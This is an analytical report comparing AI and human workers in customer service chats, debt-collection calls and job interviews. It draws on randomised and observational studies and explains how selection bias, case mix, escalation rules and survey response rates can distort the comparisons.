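| Group by earlier rating | Share of chats using the AI | Assisted agents' rating before and during the test | Estimated effect on rating | Estimated effect on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
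| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Middle | 22% | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 → 3.67 | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The assistant seems to have helped the weakest agents a great deal and harmed the best ones. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell, the share of one- and two-star ratings rose by 7 percentage points, and more customers contacted support again. This was the only group with a statistically significant change in repeat contacts.

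Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could distort the rating estimates. Agents had about 37 ratings each on average in the earlier period, so luck alone could easily move an agent's average by 0.3 points. Some agents reached the top fifth through a run of generous customers, and their ratings would have dropped afterwards with or without AI. Some in the bottom fifth had been unlucky, and their ratings would have recovered.

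Comparing the top agents who had the assistant with the top agents who didn't would remove this problem, since luck would fade equally in both groups. But the regression appears to adjust only for each agent's usual level, day-to-day changes that affect everyone, and a few features of the workload. It doesn't seem to allow the unassisted agents in each group to drift back towards the average. The similarity between the lowest group's estimated gain of 0.81 and its raw rise of 0.80 also suggests this, since it would mean that equally unlucky agents without the assistant hardly recovered at all. Some of the apparent gain at the bottom and loss at the top is therefore probably due to this drift.

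This problem affects the rise in returns less, because the researchers ranked agents by ratings, not returns. There were about nine extra returns per 1,000 chats. Most of the increase came within ten minutes of the end of the chat, which suggests these customers had left dissatisfied or hadn't finished.

The latest analysis provides little support for an early explanation of why the assistant's optional suggestions made good agents worse. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, had said in Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service* that top agents relied on suggestions less sophisticated than their own answers. But top agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest ones, and they were about as likely as others to pass over suggestions that named the wrong problem.

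Ni and colleagues now think the assistant disrupted how top agents worked. All agents handled several chats at once. Among top agents, using the assistant increased the time they spent away in other customers' chats by about 27% and slowed their replies by 9%, mostly after the stage in which the assistant offers help. The evidence for the extra time away is weak (p-value between 5% and 10%), and the researchers say the pattern is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

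### More chats an hour and the same satisfaction

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an earlier study of a similar tool, found a different pattern. It followed 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The agents worked for a large American software company and its contractors, and most were in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents got it. Like the Taobao tool, it suggested replies that agents could ignore.

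Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Customer satisfaction barely changed, with the Net Promoter Score falling 0.12 points from about 80. The share of chats resolved rose 1.3 points from 82%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The company calculated that share with an algorithm that used both the chat text and the customer's later contacts, which is a stricter test than counting a chat as resolved whenever the customer leaves without saying anything.

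The "15% more problems resolved" came from agents handling more chats, and each customer had roughly the same chance of a solution as before. The 15% is the increase in resolutions per hour, which is the number of chats per hour multiplied by the share resolved. Before the assistant, agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or 1.97. With it, they handled 0.37 more chats an hour. At the old resolution rate, those extra chats alone add 0.30 resolutions an hour, which is the whole estimated gain.

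Ratings may have changed differently in the two studies because they started at different levels. Over a third of Taobao's ratings were one or two stars, so more polite and better organised replies had plenty of room to improve them. The American company's customers were already very satisfied. Their chats also lasted about 40 minutes and mostly involved diagnosing a technical fault, so wording may have mattered less than expertise.

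The American study is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because managers chose which agents got the assistant first. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed each agent over time and compared those who already had the assistant with those who didn't. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group and had to use all the other agents instead. In another check, based on when each team's first member got the assistant, the resolution rate did rise significantly. So the study is better evidence that faster work did no harm on average than that it brought no improvement.

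Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small but statistically significant falls in resolution rates and satisfaction among the most skilled agents. To check for regression to the mean, they plotted output before and after the assistant arrived, and saw no sign that strong and weak agents were converging. But the plot shows resolutions per hour, which mostly reflects speed, so luck could still have played a part in the fall in quality. Two studies in very different workplaces now suggest some loss among the best agents, and in both, the loss doesn't show in the averages a company would normally publish.

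## A second Taobao experiment and the sorting of easy chats to AI

In the early 2024 test, Taobao's AI only advised human agents. By that summer Alibaba had built a system that answered customers itself, which it tested from 15 to 31 August. Wang and colleagues report that 302 randomly chosen customer service workers supervised the new AI while another 345 worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the August test.

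Software labelled each chat as suitable for AI or not, and only 5.8% qualified, because the AI could handle only standard requests. Payment questions made up about 55% of the chats the AI took on but only 7% of all chats. After-sales problems made up about 12% of the AI's chats and 47% of all chats. Workers with the AI supervised it on the suitable chats and handled the rest themselves. Workers without it handled everything, but the software labelled their chats too, so the researchers could compare how AI and people did on the same kinds of request.

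The AI worked out the likely problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked questions, and proposed a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures. One monitoring program looked for signs of frustration and another for requests the AI couldn't handle. Either could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted.

| Chats | Length | Customers returning within seven days | Rating |
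|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for AI (5.8%) | 15% shorter | +2.3 points | −0.41 |
| All others (94.2%) | 2% shorter | +0.2 points | +0.09 |
| All chats | 3% shorter | +0.3 points | +0.06 |

Ratings fell by 0.41 on the chats that the AI took on, but its share was so small that the average for all chats still rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Alibaba could therefore have truthfully announced that satisfaction had held steady after it introduced AI.

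The small improvement on the other chats probably came from the lighter workload. Workers with the AI switched away from those chats less often and spent about six seconds less in other customers' chats. Alibaba's pay rules may have helped too, since workers could earn a quality bonus on those chats but got a flat rate for chats suitable for AI.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI had little effect on repeat contacts, but the evidence is weaker than in the first Taobao test. The 2.3-point rise in repeat contacts has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2 points. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI would have failed a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin.

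### What happened when a human took over

The AI started 11,507 chats and finished 3,966 of them, a containment rate of 34%. That is low for chats that software had picked as suitable, though a 2024 system is a poor guide to what current systems can finish.

To see how the different handovers turned out, the researchers paired each AI chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled. They matched the chats on 12 features, including the topic, the customer's history, the worker's earlier results, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. They found a close match for all but 438 of the AI chats.

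| How the AI's chat ended | Share | Length | Returns | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished it | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points | −0.86 |
| Software found the request was beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

Wang and colleagues quote changes in the logarithm of chat length as percentages, so their 64.6% time saving on chats the AI finished corresponds to a fall of about 48%.

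Customers whose requests the AI couldn't handle were as satisfied as those who dealt with a person throughout. About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the AI finished alone, although those customers were no more likely to return. The researchers attribute these lower ratings to how the AI communicates, which fits the earlier evidence that people rate the same service lower when a machine provides it.

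The frustrated customers fared worst. They returned more often, and their ratings fell by almost a full point even though a person had taken over. Workers sent them about nine messages each, compared with ten to customers whose requests had been beyond the AI, and made less effort to find a solution. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn such a chat around and so try less, which psychologists call learned helplessness.

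The figures for these customers probably overstate the harm the AI did. The researchers selected AI chats that had already gone badly and matched them with human chats that had only started in a similar way, most of which won't have gone badly. For the chats that the AI finished, the selection should favour the AI, because neither the software nor the worker saw any reason to intervene. Customers still rated these chats 0.86 points lower than the matched human chats, so this fall in ratings is the more convincing of the two.

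Frustrated customers also seem to have answered the survey more often. Customers rated 23% of the chats in that comparison, which includes the matched human chats, and 15–17% in the other three comparisons. If the matched chats had the usual response rate of 17%, about 30% of the frustrated customers left a rating. On Samsung's site, by contrast, the unhappy customers seem to have been the ones who didn't answer.

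### How an AI can be worse at everything and still tie

Most companies have no group of workers handling the same kinds of chat without AI. They know how customers rated the AI's chats and the staff's. On Taobao, comparing those ratings would have meant comparing mostly payment questions with mostly after-sales problems.

*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter, shows how such comparisons can mislead by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 US survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had stayed in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and those who hadn't averaged 2.07. Taken at face value, hospitals make people sicker. The likelier explanation is that people who go to hospital are less healthy to begin with. The chapter splits the observed gap into two parts, which for customer service are:

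observed gap = true effect of the AI + difference the groups would have shown anyway

The gap between the AI's score and the humans' score has two parts. The true effect is the AI's score on its own contacts minus the score humans would have got on those contacts. Selection bias is the score humans would have got on the AI's contacts minus the score they got on their own. Both parts depend on how humans would have done with the AI's contacts, which the company can't observe.

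Suppose a shop gets 100 chats, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. The AI is worse than the staff at both kinds, but it handles all the easy chats and only seven of the hard ones.

| | Easy chats | Hard chats | All chats handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share satisfied by the AI | 78% | 50% | |
| Share satisfied by humans | 90% | 75% | |
| Chats sent to the AI | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Chats sent to humans | 0 | 33 | 33 |
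| AI's published score | | | 75% |
| Humans' published score | | | 75% |

The AI satisfies about 47 of its easy customers and three or four of its hard ones, which is 75% of all the customers it serves. The staff also satisfy 75% of their 33 customers, all of whom are hard. The shop can therefore truthfully report that its AI has the same satisfaction rate as its staff.

Humans would have satisfied 88% of the customers in the AI's 67 chats. The true effect of the AI is therefore 75% − 88%, or −13 points. The selection bias is 88% − 75%, or +13 points, so the two cancel. Overall, 75% of the shop's customers are satisfied, compared with 84% if humans took every chat.

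The AI's share in this example is close to the two-thirds that Klarna reported for its assistant, though the satisfaction rates are invented and Klarna's may have been very different. A manager who took the tie to mean that the AI did as well as people might give it the other 33 chats too, and overall satisfaction would then fall from 75% to 67%.

### Customers who sort themselves

Even without a routing rule, customers sort themselves between AI and staff, partly by insisting on a person. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) had participants choose repeatedly between queuing for a live agent, who would always solve the problem, and going straight to a chatbot that might fail. If it failed, they would have to queue for an agent. Participants had to sit through some of their choices in real time before they were paid, so they had a good reason to pick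 the quicker route.

Even when the chatbot route was quicker on average, the share of people who took it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if they had only wanted to save time. Most of this reluctance remained when the researchers removed any mention of a chatbot. People disliked the uncertainty and the prospect of a transfer. When a bot and a person offered the same process, about half of the participants (56 of 113) chose the person.

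People avoided the chatbot route more when all the waiting times were doubled. If the same holds when customers have more money or trouble at stake, staff will get more of the serious problems. But the topic of a chat may not show whether the AI or the staff got the harder cases. In *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, Astvansh analysed almost 480,000 chats from a US shoe retailer in 2020 and 2021. The retailer's basic bot passed 22% of its chats to a person, and customers who wanted a person mostly asked about shipping and payment. On Taobao, payment was the topic the AI most often finished alone.

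Other customers give up, and the effect on the comparison depends on where they were when they left. Castellanos and colleagues studied 17 companies whose customers wait in a text queue for a human agent. In 22% of conversations on average, the customer wrote something while waiting and nothing after the agent arrived. The share ranged from 3% to 70%. Some of these customers had got their answer and hadn't replied. At a US telecoms company, the researchers' model classified about half as having already left, or 12.6% of all conversations.

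Castellanos and colleagues believe all companies count such customers as served. This makes the staff look better, whereas Fin's rule for silent customers makes the AI look better. A company that used both rules would overstate both results, and could overstate or understate the gap between them.

#### After a bad experience

Customers who have a bad experience with an AI may avoid it next time. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), only 27% were willing to try chatbots again after one had served them badly. People may not do what they say in a survey, though. In the same survey, 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact with customer service.

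Still, even a weaker version of this habit would raise the AI's score over time. Suppose 1,000 customers use an AI that satisfies 90% of one half and 50% of the other, who have harder problems, so its score is 70%. The next time they need help, all the satisfied customers return to the AI, but only 27% of the dissatisfied ones do. The AI's score rises to 74% although it hasn't improved. About 220 customers now go to the staff, and more than four-fifths of them come from the half with harder problems.

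### Who gets the blame for an escalated contact

How a company counts escalated chats can reverse a comparison between AI and staff. Suppose an AI starts 100 chats. It finishes 60 and satisfies 45 of those customers. It passes the other 40 to staff, who satisfy 20. Staff also take 100 chats directly and satisfy 80 of those customers.

| Rule for the 40 escalated chats | AI's score | Staff's score |
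|---|---|---|
| They count for the staff | 75% | 71% |
| They count for neither | 75% | 80% |
| They count for the AI | 65% | 80% |

The first rule is probably the easiest to apply, because survey software often attributes a rating to the last person the customer dealt with. Under that rule, the AI is four points ahead of the staff. Under the third rule, which better shows what happens when a customer starts with the AI, it is 15 points behind.

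On Taobao, customers who became frustrated mostly did so during the chat, and the software usually detected it late. Their first messages were about as negative as other customers', averaging 1.73 on the researchers' 1-to-5 scale of negative feeling, compared with 1.84 for customers whose requests were beyond the AI and 1.66 for those whose chats the AI finished. If the company attributed the frustrated customers' low ratings to the staff, it would be blaming workers for something that happened before they joined.

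The timing of the handover may also make customers angrier. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology found that customers were more likely to respond emotionally, which can lead to aggression, if they learned they could talk to a person only after the chatbot had failed. But QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* reports that the pattern reversed among customers who felt they had participated a lot in the conversation, so a company can't assume that an earlier offer will always calm people down.

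### When sorting makes the AI look worse

Sorting can also make a good AI look bad, much as it made hospitals look harmful. Suppose an airline's AI satisfies 92% of customers with easy problems and 78% of those with hard ones, while the staff satisfy 90% and 75%. The airline uses the AI only at night, when most customers are stranded by cancelled flights. If the AI gets only hard problems and the staff only easy ones, the AI scores 78% and the staff 90%. The AI is three points better than the staff would have been with the same customers, but the selection bias is −15 points, so it looks 12 points worse and the airline might scrap it.

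Sorting may also affect surveys in which people recall their own experiences. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent contact with either a chatbot or a live agent. Chatbots had solved 34–42% of the problems and agents 79–87%, and average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for agents. Some of the gap may come from memory, because a chatbot's failure is easier to remember than a routine success, such as giving the opening hours. But if the chatbots got simpler problems than the agents, the true gap would be larger. We can't tell from the survey which error is bigger.

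### What adjusting for case mix can repair

Hospitals have long faced the same problem, since some treat much sicker patients than others. HCAHPS, the official US survey of hospital patients, adjusts its published scores for the mix of patients and for the way each hospital ran the survey (*Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026*, 2026). The adjustment for survey method is usually the larger one. Survey method might well matter more than customer mix, too, when a company compares a pop-up survey after an AI chat with an emailed survey after a phone call to staff.

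To adjust for case mix, the shop would calculate a score for each kind of chat and weight the scores by its overall mix of 60% easy and 40% hard chats. This would give the correct comparison, 67% for the AI and 84% for the staff. But the shop can't calculate the 84%, because its staff handled no easy chats. A company that sends all its simple questions to AI eventually loses the evidence of how well people would have answered them. The shop could recover that evidence by routinely sending a small random sample of easy chats to staff. With 1,200 such chats, all rated by customers, it would know the staff's score on easy chats to within about two points.

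When the AI and the staff both handle some chats of each kind, the adjustment can correct only for differences that the company records. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* makes this point about healthcare, where failing to measure how ill patients were can exaggerate the differences between hospitals. A shop may label two chats "refund" even though the warehouse has scanned one returned coat and lost the other. If staff handle most of the chats about lost coats, the adjusted comparison will still favour the AI.

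More data may not solve this. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook to measure each campaign's effect, then tried to reproduce the results by comparing users who had seen an ad with users who hadn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments, but 24% by the better of the two adjustment methods and 64% by the other.

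Advertising is a particularly hard case because Facebook chooses who sees an ad through rapid auctions and doesn't store all the details. A company that routes chats by a fixed rule, based on topics it records, could adjust for that rule much more accurately. But it seldom knows why a customer asked for a person, so customers' own choices would remain a problem.

The recorded labels may also mean different things for AI and staff. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* warns that hospitals code and admit patients differently, so the same entry can stand for different risks. It also describes the "case-mix adjustment fallacy" of treating any gap that remains after adjustment as a difference in quality. In customer service, an AI might file every question about money as a refund while staff keep billing disputes separate. Even after adjusting for topic, the company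 would then be comparing "refund" scores that cover different problems.

Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. *Adjusting Client-Level Risks Impacts on Home Care Organization Ranking* compared home care providers on how often their clients' incontinence began or got worse. The researchers didn't adjust for delirium or constipation, because good nurses can manage both, and adjusting for them could have hidden poor care.

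A customer's anger at the moment of handover raises the same difficulty. A company comparing the AI with its staff shouldn't adjust for that anger, because the AI may have caused it and adjusting would hide that. It should adjust when comparing workers with one another, because they didn't cause the anger and some get more angry customers than others. Wang and colleagues avoided the first error by matching chats on the customer's opening message, which was sent before the AI could have upset the customer.

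## AI debt collectors and AI job interviewers compared with humans at random

A Chinese lender and a recruitment firm in the Philippines have both compared AI with human workers using random assignment, which avoids the limits of adjusting for case mix. The lender's AI phoned borrowers who had missed a payment, and the recruitment firm's AI interviewed job applicants. Both companies recorded what the borrowers and applicants did afterwards, so the researchers could compare repayments and job starts as well as ratings.

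### Four days of calls from an AI debt collector

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied an online consumer lender with about 10 million active users, most of them under 30. The lender starts phoning on the second day after a missed payment. Each month it randomly selects 10% of borrowers who have fallen behind for the second time, excluding those with very small debts. Human callers phone half of these borrowers from the start. An AI phones the other half on days 2 to 5, and people take over on day 6.

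The researchers added up what each borrower repaid, counted later repayments as worth slightly less, and divided the total by the amount overdue. The table shows how far the AI group fell behind the group that only people called.

| Days after the due date | Who was calling the AI group | Shortfall, in percentage points of the overdue amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 |
| 5 | AI | 12 |
| 10 | People | 2 |
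| 30 | People | 0.8 |
| 360 | People | 0.7 |

By day 5 the AI group had repaid about a quarter less than the other group. Human callers then closed more than four-fifths of the gap by day 10 and over nine-tenths by day 30, but never closed the rest. The average overdue payment among the lender's late borrowers was 1,128 yuan, so a 0.7-point gap is about 8 yuan, or a little over a dollar.

This matters mostly because the effect extended to later payments. Among borrowers whom only people had called, 60% missed their next monthly payment, and the share was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group. The difference was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment after that.

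Choi and colleagues conclude that contact with an AI alienates borrowers from the company. For comparison, borrowers whose first call fell on a weekend or came from an inexperienced caller also repaid less on the first day, by 1.5 and 1.1 points, but they caught up within days. The researchers acknowledge that these callers were still far more effective than the AI, so a person as ineffective as the AI might do the same lasting damage.

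The lender's rules may also explain some of the later missed payments. A borrower in the AI group who fell behind again usually got the AI again, so many of these borrowers had more than four days of AI calls over the year. They may also have learned that a late payment brings only a few days of calls from a machine. Repeat AI calls can't explain why more of the AI group missed the next payment, unless those borrowers already expected them, but they make the effect a year later weaker evidence that the first four days did lasting damage.

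#### Borrowers who stayed with the AI

The lender leaves nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI permanently, while people take over larger debts by day 6. Choi and colleagues compared borrowers just below this limit with borrowers just above it, reasoning that someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Here the AI's shortfall grew from 4 points on day 2 to 9 points after a month, and was still about 5 points after a year. It ended up at only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores, but was much larger for those with poor scores. The AI could remind borrowers who had forgotten to pay, but those who are short of money need more persuading.

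#### Promises made to a machine

Part of the human callers' advantage came from phoning borrowers more often, which an AI could also do. On day 2, people called each borrower about 29% more often than the AI did. Using differences among the human callers, the researchers estimate that the shorter gaps between calls explain only 1.7 points of the AI's 9-point shortfall that day.

The human callers were also quicker to phone borrowers' "emergency contacts", who are usually parents or colleagues. In April 2022 the lender barred both human callers and the AI from doing this before day 5. The AI's shortfall through day 4 then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. The lender was also upgrading the AI during the study, so the new rule may not account for the whole drop.

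The larger problem was the conversation itself. Among first calls that borrowers answered, the AI's lasted 28 seconds on average, 19 seconds less than people's. Borrowers hung up on the AI within ten seconds about as often as they hung up on people, so they weren't simply refusing to talk to it. About 44% promised the AI that they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a person. Borrowers who promised a person were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI.

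The promise rates alone would have been misleading, because the lender counted only promises to pay the same day when the AI called, but also counted promises to pay the next day when a person called. A research assistant who read 200 transcripts also found that the AI's software counted slightly too many promises. The repayments show the same gap, and they don't depend on how promises were counted.

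Higher repayment is good for the lender, though not always for a borrower who needs the money for rent. The amount repaid reliably measures whether the AI did the job the lender gave it, but not whether it treated the borrower well.

### An AI that interviewed job applicants

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the call-centre company Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

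The agent, "Anna AI", ran on a large language model, immediately told applicants that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In both groups, a recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's scores on a standard test, and decided whether to offer a job. The experiment therefore compares AI with people only at interviewing.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
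|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% | none |

These figures include everyone PSG assigned to the AI, even though about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine and 7% ended in a technical failure. The AI led to about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to sixteen.

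The last row of the table, derived from Jabarian and Henkel's counts, shows that PSG's retention after a month rose 17% because more people started work, not because those who started stayed longer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes applicants who accepted an offer and started work as 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them. In Jabarian and Henkel's paper, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

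#### Better interviews or more generous recruiters

Recruiters decided who got an offer, and they knew whether an AI had done the interview. They gave the AI's interviews a higher average score (2.01 out of 3, against 1.90 for their own), although applicants in the AI group did slightly worse on the language test. They may have scored more generously when they hadn't been present at the interview.

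People who accepted a job offer after an AI interview were more likely to start work than those interviewed by a human. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. Lower hiring standards alone therefore seem an unlikely explanation for the extra recruits, because we would then expect more of them to drop out before or soon after starting.

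The transcripts suggest a better explanation for the extra offers. The AI covered a median of nine of the 14 possible topics, compared with five for human interviewers, who more often cut interviews short because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. The AI's interviews also had more of the back-and-forth that was associated with job offers in interviews run by people. This gives recruiters more information when they decide, although the transcripts can't prove that it caused the extra offers.

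#### What applicants thought

PSG sent a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 14% completed it. When asked how likely they were to recommend the firm, respondents gave an average of 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.25 implies that the AI was at most about 0.1 points worse among those who answered, which is reasonable evidence that the two did about equally well on this question. However, applicants found the AI less natural to talk to.

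The weak point is that a larger share of the AI group answered the survey. On a question about gender discrimination, PSG had 1,818 answers from the AI group and 346 from the human group, or about 45 for every 1,000 applicants assigned to the AI and 26 for every 1,000 assigned to a person. PSG may have invited the groups at different rates, or applicants may have been more willing to answer after an AI interview. The discrimination result therefore needs caution too. About 3% of respondents in the AI group reported discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group, which was only 22 people.

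Jabarian and Henkel also conclude that applicants didn't hold the AI against the employer, because offer acceptance rates didn't differ significantly between the AI group (92.1%) and the human group (93.6%). The confidence interval runs from about 3 points lower for the AI group to no difference, so a small negative reaction is still quite possible.

### Most applicants chose the AI

In the group with a choice, 78% of those who decided chose the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI could interview a remote applicant straight away. The firm's procedure may also have raised the AI's share a little, because the AI phoned applicants who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

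Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores (3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skill) than those who chose a person (3.37 and 49.8). If PSG had let everyone choose and then compared the two groups, the comparison would have had the selection bias in the hospital formula. PSG could have concluded that AI interviews led to worse hires when the difference was that weaker candidates had chosen the AI.

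The gap in test scores might partly reflect the interview itself, since some applicants drop out between the interview and the test. To check, Jabarian and Henkel compared applicants who chose the AI with those PSG had assigned to it, and made the same comparison for human recruiters. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and only one of the four remained significant after they adjusted for other factors, so applicants did sort themselves, but not very strongly.

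Using AI can also affect who applies. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment that randomly varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about how a service would match them with employers. About a quarter fewer took part when told that the service used AI. PSG's applicants had already applied, so the 78% can't show how many people would not have applied if the job advertisement had mentioned an AI interview.

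Dropping out partway has a similar effect. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews for other jobs, researchers invited all 4,323 applicants to an interview of 30 to 40 minutes, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who did were probably keener on the job. A company that counted only completed AI interviews would attribute the effects of that enthusiasm to the AI. Jabarian and Henkel avoid this by counting everyone assigned.

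### Why the AI lost one comparison and won the other

The simplest explanation is that the tasks differ. A debt collector asks people to do something unpleasant, and they comply partly because they feel an obligation to the person asking. A job applicant wants the job and so has a strong reason to answer the interviewer's questions fully. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025), a study of late borrowers at a bank, supports this explanation. Borrowers who spoke with a bank agent were more likely to catch up and less likely to fall behind again than those who didn't, and the likeability of the agent's voice affected repayment.

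The Chinese lender's AI did badly at talking to borrowers, but AI can still help to collect debts in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports an experiment in the Netherlands in which an algorithm that decided whom to call brought in more repayments with fewer calls than human officers who made those decisions themselves.

The systems were also very different. The lender's AI, studied on cases from 2021 and 2022, sorted each borrower's reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. PSG's AI used a language model from 2025 that could respond to what an applicant had just said. A current system might well collect debts better, but we can't tell how much better from the lender's results.

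Two recent papers give partial evidence on how well AI handles debt collection. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reports that current voice systems often respond to a speaker's words and ignore the tone, which would be a handicap with a distressed or evasive borrower. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 language models on simulated debt negotiations and found that most struggled. But the best open model tested only matched GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a simulation doesn't measure whether real borrowers pay.

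Whether better models would close the gap depends on why borrowers kept fewer promises to the AI. If the reason was that the AI was clumsy, the gap should shrink as the AI improves. If people feel less obliged to a machine however well it talks, the gap would last as long as they know they are talking to one. Choi and colleagues also raise the possibility that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with human callers too.

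The division of labour also matters. PSG's recruiters read the transcripts and made the decisions, so they could catch a poor interview before it kept anyone from being hired. The lender's AI had to collect the money on its own until day 6. The lender also followed borrowers for a year, while Jabarian and Henkel's main results stop after a month, in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave within a year. Because the task, the system, the role of people and the length of follow-up all differ, these two experiments can't show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

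### What a rating or a first week would have told each company

If PSG had relied on its survey, it would have reported that applicants were equally happy with AI and human interviewers. That was roughly true of those who answered, but the report would have left out the rise in job offers, which is the reason to use the AI.

A count of offers after one week might have made the AI look worse than human interviewers. For remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. A human recruiter can decide soon after an interview, while the AI's interviews wait for someone to review them. After a week, PSG would have seen only about half of these offers in the AI group and a clear majority in the human group. The whole hiring process was also slower with the AI, taking a median of 22 days from application to first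 day, compared with 19 with human interviewers.

The lender's result would have been wrong in a different way. After five days the AI was 12 points behind, and a manager might have scrapped it. After ten days, with people making the calls, the gap had narrowed to 2 points and was still closing, so the manager might have expected it to disappear. Neither result would have shown the missed payments in later months.

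Short tests can also overstate the benefit of an upgrade. The lender improved its AI five times during the study and randomly assigned borrowers to the old or new version while both were running. Between the first version and the fourth, the amount collected by day 5 rose by 3 points, or about 8%. People took over on day 6, and the gain shrank to 1.2 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The better AI had mostly collected money that people would have collected a day later. A vendor could have truthfully advertised an 8% gain, while the human callers' figures fell because the easier borrowers had already paid.

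Choi and colleagues don't report a satisfaction score. If the lender had surveyed borrowers, the AI might have scored well, because a 28-second call is easier to sit through than a longer one with someone who presses for a promise to pay. A high rating for a debt collector could even be a sign of weak performance.

Costs should be compared over the same time horizon. After subtracting callers' pay, Choi and colleagues found that the AI's shortfall after a year was no longer significant for the average borrower, but was still about 0.4 points when larger debts counted for more. They left out the cost of hiring and training people and of building the AI. For interviews, Jabarian and Henkel estimate that PSG would need thousands of interviews to recover a $10,000 set-up cost in a low-wage country, and would never recover it at the highest AI price they considered. They based the AI prices on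 another vendor's public rates, so these estimates are illustrative and don't show PSG's actual costs.

### How far the results carry

Each experiment covers one company. The lender's customers are mostly young people in China who pay about 24% interest a year, and the job applicants were seeking entry-level work in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, lists the single provider, labour market and type of job as limits on the interview result. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited for now to high-volume, structured roles.

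Both companies also supplied the data. The researchers could check that the groups looked alike before the calls or interviews began, which no outsider could do with Klarna's figures, but they relied on the companies' records for the outcomes. PSG had no part in the analysis, and Jabarian and Henkel registered their plan in advance. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's Chief AI Economist on 1 August 2025, after the study was complete and before the August version of the paper appeared. The paper discloses the post, which doesn't change the random assignment but does give him a continuing interest in the company.

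A refund chat resembles a job interview when the customer is entitled to the money and only has to explain the problem. It is closer to debt collection when the company wants the customer to accept a refusal or pay a disputed bill. Both comparisons are loose because neither experiment involved customer service. Jabarian and Henkel wrote in August 2025 that real-world evidence on voice agents was scarce. The customer service experiments at T-Tech and Taobao don't show how AI working alone compares with humans, because T-Tech compared its AI with an older bot and Taobao had workers supervise theirs.

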